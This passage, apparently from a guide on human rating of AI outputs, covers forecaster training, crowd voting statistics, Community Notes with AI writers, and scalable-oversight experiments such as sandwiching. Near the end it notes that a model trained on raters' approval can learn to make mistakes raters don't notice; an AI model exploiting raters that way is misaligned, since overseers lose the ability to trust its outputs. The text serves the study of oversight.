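Probability training lowered the scores by 8–13%, a large improvement for 45 minutes of work. Working in a team rather than alone lowered them by 17–22%, but team members also received lessons in explaining and criticising forecasts, so discussion may not account for the whole improvement. Training helped less consistently at other times. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in a question's first week and equally well in its last week.

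These improvements are modest in absolute terms. Untrained people who worked alone in the second year scored about 0.39, the same as someone who always put 56% on the correct answer to yes-or-no questions. Trained teams did about as well as someone who always put 63% on the correct answer. Training also reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. When forecasters said they were 100% certain early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

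After the first year, the organisers put the top 2%, 60 people, in five elite teams and called them "superforecasters". In the second year this group scored 0.19, as if they had always put 69% on the correct answer. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that they did not fall back towards the average, as they should have if their first-year success had been luck, and that the same was true of the following year's selection.

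Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The organisers chose them for their skill and then gave them a title and talented colleagues, so nobody can say how much of their lead came from each of these. General skill was also not the only predictor of accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) lists political knowledge among the main predictors, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

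The project became famous for a comparison with professionals. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin disputed the comparison in 2022. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, while the project's came from its best statistical method for combining many people's answers. That difference could explain the gap, which doesn't show how well individual analysts would have scored. The case for training doesn't depend on this dispute, because the project assigned training to volunteers at random.

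### When subject knowledge wins

Forecasts about AI are a harder test of general forecasting skill. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. On the first 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI benchmarks, however, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

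One of these questions was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had put 2.3% on that outcome and specialists 8.6%. As answers to a yes-or-no question, these forecasts would earn Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67. The specialists were closer, but a forecast of 50% would have scored better than both.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed that by July.

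One surprise, the speed of AI progress, affected most of these forecasts, so they were not independent tests of skill. Anyone who habitually expects fast change would have looked good. Specialists in the 2022 tournament may have had this habit, since they also expected more progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

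Todd's account of his own mistakes is a better clue to what subject knowledge contributes. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He hadn't known whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. General training teaches people to start from the past, but not which part of the past to use or how to read the scale. Someone who knows the field could explain both points in an afternoon, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for them.

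Years of experience in a field don't guarantee accurate forecasts about it either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

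People with general skill seem to do as well as specialists where the past is a fair guide, and worse where a subject has changed recently in ways that mainly insiders have noticed. Raters of medical answers face both situations. A trained non-expert can check a dose that has stayed the same for twenty years, but may not know that doctors abandoned a treatment last spring. AI systems can now supply general forecasting skill too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best ones level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

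### Training towards a wrong answer

Feedback teaches raters to agree with the answer key, even where the key is wrong. If a rater judges every item correctly but the key is wrong on 5% of them, the rater will score 95%. A conscientious rater who accepts the corrections will learn to repeat the key's mistakes. The score will then rise to 100% while true accuracy falls to 95%, so the training will appear to have worked in the company's records.

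The Gravity Spy team had planned to promote volunteers according to how well they agreed with labels that the image-recognition software gave with high confidence, which would have saved the scientists from labelling test items. But some of those labels were wrong, so the team used images that experts had classified instead.

Expert categories can also be wrong or too coarse. Volunteers and software classified a distinct kind of low-frequency glitch as a "blip" until LIGO scientists looked closely and gave it its own class. Before then, the only correct choice for a volunteer who noticed the difference would have been "none of the above".

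That button has become one of the project's best features. Volunteers collect images that fit no existing class, search for similar ones and propose new classes, with more than 30 proposals drafted so far. One proposed class was the "crown", which LIGO scientists independently identified at about the same time under another name. Software trained on the volunteers' examples performed about as well as software trained on the scientists'. Volunteers also discovered "paired doves", glitches that resemble the signal from merging black holes and could lead to false detections.

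These discoveries depended on scientists reading the proposals, and the scientists took many months to answer some of them. A company that adds a "something else is wrong" option to its form will likewise have to pay specialists to read what raters enter.

An answer key can also change with the latest complaint. Mellers and Horowitz, in *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, describe how intelligence analysts become more likely to warn of a threat after being blamed for missing one, and less likely after being blamed for a false alarm. "With this process, improvement is impossible," they write. Raters will shift their judgments in the same way if their managers scold them for whichever mistake a customer noticed last. Managers can avoid this by showing raters how often, over many items, they miss faults and how often they wrongly flag good answers.

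The company can also let raters challenge the answer key if they can cite a source, and omit items the specialists disagreed on from the early lessons. It should reserve some test items whose answers rest on stronger evidence than specialist consensus, such as a later diagnosis, and never use them for feedback. If raters' agreement with the key rises during training but their accuracy on the reserved items falls, they are probably learning the key's mistakes.

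## Combining several raters' judgments

Even trained raters make mistakes, so organisers often have several people judge each item and combine their answers. At the prices used earlier, five non-experts cost as much as one specialist. Whether the five do better depends on how often each is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same items.

### Snapshot Serengeti

Between 2010 and 2013, 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park took 1.2 million sets of one to three photographs. More than 28,000 registered volunteers and about 40,000 unregistered ones classified them online, according to *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015). The volunteers took no test, and their only preparation was a simple tutorial. They could pick an animal from a list of 48 species and groups, narrow the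 list by features such as horn shape, or click "nothing here". The site had no "I don't know" button because people had overused it in an earlier trial.

Volunteers classified images faster than the cameras took them, so each image went to about 27 people on average. The project labeled each image with the species that got the most votes. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) report in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* that this plurality vote agreed with experts on 97.9% of 3,829 random images. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time.

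The test slightly favoured the volunteers. When an expert disagreed with the vote, two of the researchers looked again and decided which was right, but if the expert and the vote made the same mistake, it usually went unnoticed. The vote's lead over single experts, who scored 96.6%, is also uncertain, because the 2015 paper gives the same figure for the volunteers' combined answers on a similar set of images.

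The vote was also much less accurate for some species than for others. It was right on every giraffe and hippopotamus, but on only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves, small, insect-eating relatives of hyenas. Some striking animals were easy to identify even if they rarely appeared. Among the rest, the rarer a species was, the more often volunteers missed it or reported it by mistake. They had fewer chances to learn what it looked like, and people are keen to report something unusual. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy was still low after 30 views.

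When several experts counted the animals in the same photograph, they agreed only 74% of the time. The volunteers' median count matched the experts' count 75% of the time. Because the experts disagreed with each other so often, it is hard to tell from these results whether they counted better than the volunteers.

High overall accuracy can hide errors on rare animals, whether the labels come from a vote or a single rater, and the same is probably true of rare faults in AI outputs. A company therefore has to test the vote on extra examples of each rare fault. For the same reason, the Serengeti researchers had experts check extra images that the vote had labelled as rare species.

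### Using disagreement to choose items for review

Swanson and colleagues calculated three measures of how far to trust each vote. Fraction support is the share of volunteers who chose the winning answer. Fraction blank is the share who clicked "nothing here" on an image that the vote said contained an animal. Evenness measures how widely the votes for different animals are spread:

J = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

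Here S is the number of species that volunteers named and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. Evenness is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are split equally. If seven people say wildebeest, five say buffalo and three say topi (an antelope), wildebeest wins with a fraction support of 0.47 and an evenness of 0.95. If fourteen say wildebeest and one says buffalo, fraction support is 0.93 and evenness is 0.35.

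Evenness was the best predictor of whether the vote was right. The vote was correct on 99.8% of images with an evenness below 0.5, but on only 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. Fraction blank was better at identifying images in which even the experts could not name the animal, probably because some volunteers answered "nothing here" rather than guess. A project can therefore send experts the images with high evenness and accept the vote on the rest. A project studying a rare species should also send them uncertain images of similar-looking animals, since some of those will show the rare species.

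A company could choose outputs for specialists in the same way, but it would need a different threshold. When five raters answer a yes-or-no question, a four-to-one vote has an evenness of 0.72, so a threshold of 0.5 would send the specialist every item without a unanimous vote. The specialist would never see a unanimous mistake, because if all five raters approve the dangerous ibuprofen answer, the vote's evenness is 0.

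### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five raters are each right on 75% of yes-or-no items, and one rater's mistake on an item makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

Σ (from k = 3 to 5) C(5, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(5−k) ≈ 0.896

So five mediocre raters together are right 89.6% of the time, and 25 of them would be right 99.7% of the time.

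Now suppose that all the raters fail on the same tenth of the items, though each is still right on 75% overall. Each is then right on 83.3% of the remaining items (0.75 / 0.9). A majority of five is right on 96.5% of those and on none of the shared tenth, which makes 86.8% overall. Adding more raters brings the figure closer to 90% but cannot raise it above that.

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of raters:

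n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of raters and r is the correlation between their errors. In the example, any two raters are both wrong on 12.5% of items, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of one rater's errors (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875) gives r = 1/3. The five raters are therefore worth about 2.1 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than three. Doubling the team to ten would raise the effective number only to 2.5, while halving the correlation would raise it to 3. A company with five similar raters may thus gain more by replacing some of them with people from other backgrounds than by hiring five more of the same kind.

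The formula is exact for the variance of an average, such as a mean score out of ten, but only a rough guide to votes, as Snapshot Serengeti shows. If the volunteers' errors had been independent, a vote among five people who were each right 85% of the time should have been right at least 97% of the time. It was right about 90% of the time, because some images were hard for everyone. Accuracy still rose to 95% with ten people and about 98% with twenty, because the right answer was the most popular one on most of the hard images, so adding voters made it more likely to win. The accuracy of a large vote is limited by the share of items on which a wrong answer is the most popular.

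When each rater is more likely to get an item wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a missing warning, a majority of five notices it 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. Raters may make the same mistake because they share a gap in their knowledge or a quirk of perception, such as the tendency of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers to see spiral galaxies as turning anticlockwise. Voting can also help less on text than it did on wildlife photographs. In one fact-checking experiment, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, but a majority vote of just three independent raters, each 75.1% accurate, would have reached 84.5%.

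### When one rater sees what the others miss

*Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (Egna, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) compared Snapshot Serengeti with two other projects that used the same kind of vote. A project in the Peruvian rainforest scored 93.5%, but Wildwatch Kenya scored 83.4%. Nearly 90% of Wildwatch Kenya's errors were images that contained an animal but were voted empty. The vote was usually right when it named an animal.

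Wildwatch Kenya's cameras took one photograph at a time, whereas the other projects' cameras mostly took three. Volunteers who can flick through three photographs notice a distant animal because it moves. Wildwatch Kenya's volunteers lacked this advantage, but its experts saw the images in sequence, so part of the gap between the two groups came from the experts' better evidence rather than greater skill at spotting animals.

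In one of the researchers' examples, a volunteer spots a giraffe far in the background but nine others click "empty", so the majority vote labels the image empty. Many similar cases arise in rating AI outputs. A missing warning, for example, is easy to overlook but hard to dispute once someone points it out. For such faults, a company can send an answer to a specialist even if only one or two raters flag it.

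The table assumes five independent raters who each notice 30% of a certain kind of fault and wrongly flag 5% of good answers.

| Flags needed | Faulty answers caught | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 23% |
| Two | 47% | 2% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

If 20 of 1,000 answers are faulty, a specialist who reviews every answer with at least one flag will read about 240 answers and find 17 of the faults. Requiring two flags cuts the reading to about 32 answers but finds only nine faults. The majority rule finds three. The company has to weigh the harm of a missed fault against the specialist's time, and for a warning about bleeding it should probably have the specialist read all 240 or so answers.

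### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

An ordinary vote also gives good raters too little weight. Suppose two raters are right 90% of the time, three others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, so the company would do better to ask just one of the good raters. If it instead weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy, a good rater's vote counts more than five times as much as a weak one's, and the group is right 92.7% of the time.

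Test items are the obvious way to find p. Without them, a company can use a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the raters' error rates and the true answers together. In the table, raters A, B and C have judged 20 chatbot answers.

| Number of answers | A | B | C | Majority | Estimated chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flags | Flags | Flags | Faulty | 99.6% |
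| 1 | Flags | Flags | Approves | Faulty | 92% |
| 1 | Flags | Approves | Flags | Faulty | 77% |
| 1 | Approves | Flags | Flags | Faulty | 77% |
| 1 | Flags | Approves | Approves | Good | 14% |
| 1 | Approves | Flags | Approves | Good | 14% |
| 3 | Approves | Approves | Flags | Good | 4% |
| 7 | Approves | Approves | Approves | Good | 0.2% |

The calculation can start by treating the majority's verdicts as true, so eight answers count as faulty and twelve as good. By that standard, each rater missed one of the eight faulty answers. A and B each wrongly flagged one good answer, and C wrongly flagged three.

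The next step uses these error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be faulty. For example, if only C flagged an answer, the chance of a fault before looking at the votes is 8/20, or 0.4. If the answer is faulty, A and B missed the fault and C caught it. The probability of a faulty answer with these votes is 0.4 × 1/8 × 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.0055. If the answer is good, A and B were right and C raised a false alarm. The probability of a good answer with these votes is 0.6 × 11/12 × 11/12 × 3/12 ≈ 0.126. The chance of a fault given the votes is therefore 0.0055 / (0.0055 + 0.126), or about 4%. The last column of the table gives this probability for every pattern of votes.

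The company then re-estimates the error rates, using these probabilities instead of the majority's verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. With enough items, the method can identify people who click at random or flag nearly everything, and it gives their votes little weight.

But suppose C is the only one of the three who knows about warfarin, and the three answers that only C flagged all lack the warning. Then eleven answers are faulty. C missed one of them and raised no false alarms, while A and B missed four each. The method rates C as the worst of the three raters when C is the best. It gives C's lone flags less weight than A's or B's, and further rounds raise C's estimated false-alarm rate from 25% to about 29%.

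This happens because the calculation assumes that, given the true answer, raters make their mistakes independently. A and B approve the dangerous answers because they lack the same knowledge, but the calculation counts their approvals as independent evidence. If the company also pays or dismisses people according to these estimates, C will either leave or learn to keep quiet. To avoid this, the company can estimate error rates from test items that include answers with missing warnings, and have a specialist read C's reasons before counting C's flags as errors.

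### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) had professional fact-checkers and lay raters judge 207 news articles that Facebook's software had picked out for fact-checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, spending up to half an hour on it during their trial task. The 1,128 lay raters, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, saw only headlines and opening sentences and spent about 36 seconds on each article. The researchers averaged the lay ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

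All three professionals chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When lay raters could see who had published an article, the average score from eight of them correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66. Ten lay ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

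Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match fact-checkers, but their main comparison makes the crowd look better than it was. An average of three people's scores contains less random error than one person's, so other raters' scores correlate more strongly with it. If a fourth fact-checker's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the three, as theirs did with one another, the correlation with their average would be about 0.72 (0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3)). By that standard, the 22 lay raters nearly matched one professional, which is still impressive given that they had not read the articles.

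Lay raters agreed with professional fact-checkers most often when the professionals agreed with each other. Each comparison paired an article that most of the three fact-checkers called true with one that most did not. Together, 26 lay raters scored the true article higher at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous on both articles, and 74–78% of the time when they had not.

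Choosing raters who had more political knowledge or thought more analytically did not significantly improve the judgments of a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. So screening still saves money when a company combines many ratings.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that crowds did worse. The team chose popular articles from sources known for publishing false stories and had people judge them within 72 hours of publication. Simple votes by ordinary or politically balanced crowds were right less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two members of the team, suggests reasons for the difference.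 Many of the articles that Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were better established, and some came from mainstream publishers, whose articles lay people seem to judge more accurately. Godel and colleagues also showed raters the whole article instead of the headline.

A company that checks a chatbot's answers about current events works under conditions closer to those of the second experiment. The errors are new, nobody has debunked them yet, and the text around them is often persuasive.

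### Community Notes

Balancing a crowd by party requires knowing each member's party. X, formerly Twitter, doesn't need this information for Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

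Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, describe the algorithm in *Birdwatch*. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and i_u is the user's own generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n stand for the viewpoints of the user and the note. Nobody tells the algorithm what these viewpoints are. It infers them from who rates which notes alike, and they turn out to follow the political left and right closely. What remains, i_n, is the note's score, and X requires at least 0.40.

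The algorithm fits these numbers to the ratings but penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n. Suppose a note's ratings are 0.4 higher than expected and all come from users with a viewpoint of 1. Setting either i_n or f_n to 0.4 would explain this equally well, but the penalty would be 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024 for i_n and only 0.03 × 0.4² = 0.0048 for f_n. The algorithm therefore attributes most of the praise to shared politics. If half the praise comes from users at 1 and half from users at −1, only a higher i_n can explain it, because any value of f_n that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other.

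The penalty also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), it works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with ten ratings must therefore average about 0.76 to pass, after adjusting for raters' generosity and viewpoint, while a note with fifty needs only about 0.47.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the algorithm was better than an ordinary vote in which 84% of raters had to approve. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the vote. But the researchers used that survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best performer in such a comparison usually does well partly by luck. In a second survey, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%,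 although some of those notes had scored too low for X to show them. The algorithm is probably better than the vote, but by less than the first survey suggests.

The notes seem to be accurate, at least on one well-studied subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical researchers, in a 2024 JAMA paper, found 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That figure doesn't account for misleading posts that never got a note.

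Most proposed notes never appear, and those that do are late. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a lower median of 15.3 hours to a post's first helpful note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict, though 88% of the notes never get one. Some verdicts also change, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30% of the notes X had displayed later disappeared.

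Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. For notes that both the rule and X's own system would publish, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours. A better formula can't do much to shorten the time people take to write and rate notes.

Requiring agreement between political opponents suits questions where politics sways raters, such as whether a chatbot's summary of an election dispute is fair. It would not help with the ibuprofen answer, because people on the left and the right are equally likely not to know about warfarin. The requirement can also reject a true statement that one side dislikes. Like the Dawid-Skene method, the 2022 algorithm penalised dissent. It dropped raters who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time.

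### AI writers and human raters

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write Community Notes, with human raters deciding which notes to show. By June 2026 the largest of these systems, built by X's Community Notes team, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because the system deletes a note when the first few ratings are bad. The daily number of helpful notes has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. On 30% of the posts with a helpful note, only people had proposed notes.

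The success rates of AI and human notes are hard to compare directly. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18% of AI-written notes became visible, more than double the human rate. But AI writers are only allowed to write about posts that users have already questioned, where a note is more likely to succeed. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They found that 13% of the AI notes became visible, against 18% of the human notes, mainly because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Individual raters nevertheless preferred the AI notes. Raters near the political centre scored them about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, and on the researchers' fitted curve it disappears well to the right. Raters also tended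 to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

Ratings have not kept up with the number of proposed notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that proposed notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3%. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026 in which its model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

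Li and Bakker, like Miller and colleagues, measured whether raters found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. X's team trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful, so the model can learn to make mistakes that raters don't notice, as can a chatbot trained on human preferences. Reporters for the Columbia Journalism Review found numerous AI-written notes that were inaccurate or left out crucial context, even though raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones.

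The mistakes may also be more alike than before. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. An error that one of those systems tends to make can now recur in thousands of notes, and the raters will catch it only if enough of them know it is wrong. To find out how often they catch such errors, X could have specialists check a random sample of the displayed AI notes, as the medical researchers did for vaccines.

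## Testing whether AI help lets non-experts judge beyond their knowledge

If five raters approve the ibuprofen answer because none of them knows about warfarin, a sixth rater with the same gap won't help. An AI system might help, since its training data probably covered drug interactions in detail. But the raters would then have to decide whether to believe it, and the system explaining the answer could be the one that wrote it. Researchers call this problem of how people can judge AI systems that know more or can do more than they do "scalable oversight".

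### Putting a model between two groups of people

Methods for judging AI work beyond one's own knowledge are hard to test, because somebody has to know the right answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Those ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model. They can use almost any technique, but may not consult specialists or anything specialists have written on the subject. Specialists only score the result at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, give the example of people without medical training who try to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature.

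If the non-experts do nearly as well as specialists would have, and have good reason to think so before anyone scores them, the method might also work on models that outperform every specialist. A company can use the same test to check whether it still needs the pharmacist. It would probably drop the ban on written sources, since its raters can look things up in their normal work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. It has people with little knowledge of software development direct a model that writes software requirements, and measures success by how close they come to specialist supervision.

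### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, simplified the design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. Both tasks used four-option questions. One took exam questions, ranging from school to professional level, from the MMLU benchmark. The other took questions about stories of some 5,000 words from the QuALITY benchmark. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it or any other source.

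| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Specialists or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model did much better than either the model or people alone. But this result covers only four people per task. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each task because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, and sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. This also removed the two people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them in real oversight. They don't seem to have learned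 much from it, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the work to the second.

The help also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote's confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

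Participants could have reached 75% on the exam questions without judging anything the model told them. Suppose that, as in the earlier calculation for GPQA, people guess at random when they don't know. Participants who scored 57.2% alone then knew about 43% of the answers ((57.2 − 25) / 75). If they answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score

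0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%.

They actually scored 75.4%. A match this close must be partly luck, because the model was presumably worse than usual on questions that people found hard, and careful questioning could get better answers from it than a single direct question.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, checked the transcripts for signs that participants answered what they knew and deferred on the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues think this strategy "likely contributed" to the good results. Their caution is warranted, because participants presumably asked the most about the questions they found hardest, so the transcripts don't show that asking did any harm.

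The story task had no such pattern. Participants knew little about a story they hadn't read, and some checked the model by asking it for a quotation and then searching the text for it. The calculation gives 72% for that task, and participants scored 77%, though with 100 questions the difference could be due to chance.

This strategy beats the model only if the rater has knowledge the model lacks. Otherwise, a rater who follows the strategy gets exactly the score the model would get alone. Most non-experts are probably now in that position on exam questions.

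### The baseline of simple deference

A company that compares raters with and without AI help can see a large gain even if the raters have stopped judging. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, while raters working alone get 60% right. Raters who copied all the model's answers would score 80%.

| What the rater does | Model's 800 right answers kept | Model's 200 wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
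|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 480 | 120 | 60% |
| Accepts every answer | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Accepts nine in ten, at random | 720 | 20 | 74% |
| Doubts often | 640 | 120 | 76% |
| Checks well | 760 | 100 | 86% |

Raters who switch from answering alone to accepting every AI answer gain 20 points of accuracy, but the number of errors they correct falls from 120 to zero. If the company then trains the model on their verdicts, it will reward the model for whatever it already says. Any method of helping raters should therefore achieve higher accuracy than simple deference, where the rater accepts every answer.

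In general, a rater with help scores

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

where a is the model's accuracy, s is the share of its right answers that the rater overturns, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the rater corrects. This is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that is right 80% of the time, the rater has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they overturn right ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19. A rater who corrects half of that model's errors can afford to overturn only about 2.6% of its right answers.

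Like the liberal rater in the earlier comparison of error rates, the rater who doubts often is more useful than you would expect from a score of 76%, because they dispute 60% of the wrong answers and only 20% of the right ones. A specialist who reads the 280 disputed answers will find 120 of the 200 errors. The random accepter's doubts don't help find errors, because they fall on right and wrong answers equally often. A company should therefore treat a method as adding oversight only if c is clearly larger than s.

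### Raters who did worse than the model

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether participants could score higher than they would by simply deferring to the AI. The extended version of the paper, released under the same title (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the preliminary experiment most fully. The researchers recruited 192 people on Prolific to answer four two-option questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and knew that it was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it directly, it answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

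Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, four points worse than if they had always deferred to the model. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they also got wrong about 100 of the 576 questions the model answered correctly, or 18%. The ratio c/s was therefore about 2, but beating a model that is right 75% of the time requires a ratio above 3. Tossing a coin would have corrected half of the model's wrong answers, so the model's influence must have prevented some corrections that participants would otherwise have made by luck.

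Some people caught real errors. In 40 of the 72 cases, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different lines of questioning. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would probably work less well on a model that was wrong but consistent.

Half the participants also saw arguments that the model had written for each of the two answers, a format that Google DeepMind has also tested. These participants scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but the preregistered analysis found no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped on questions the model got wrong. Because that analysis was exploratory and the abstract of the final version omits the result, it is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

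These participants had a median of seven minutes per question and couldn't use the internet, so the main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions in the same four subjects, at $17.50 a question. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without 74%.

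Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. When they found nothing against the answer, many took that as confirmation. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided," one wrote about a legal question. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Some of the increase may have been sensible, since a person who knows that the model is usually right, and finds nothing against its answer, has a reason to trust it a little more. Participants also moved towards the model's answer more strongly when it was right. But research should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers, and it raised that confidence instead. Offering later participants $15 for each correct answer didn't change this.

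The lists did not help much. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People with a list became more hesitant about the model's right answers but no more hesitant about its wrong ones.

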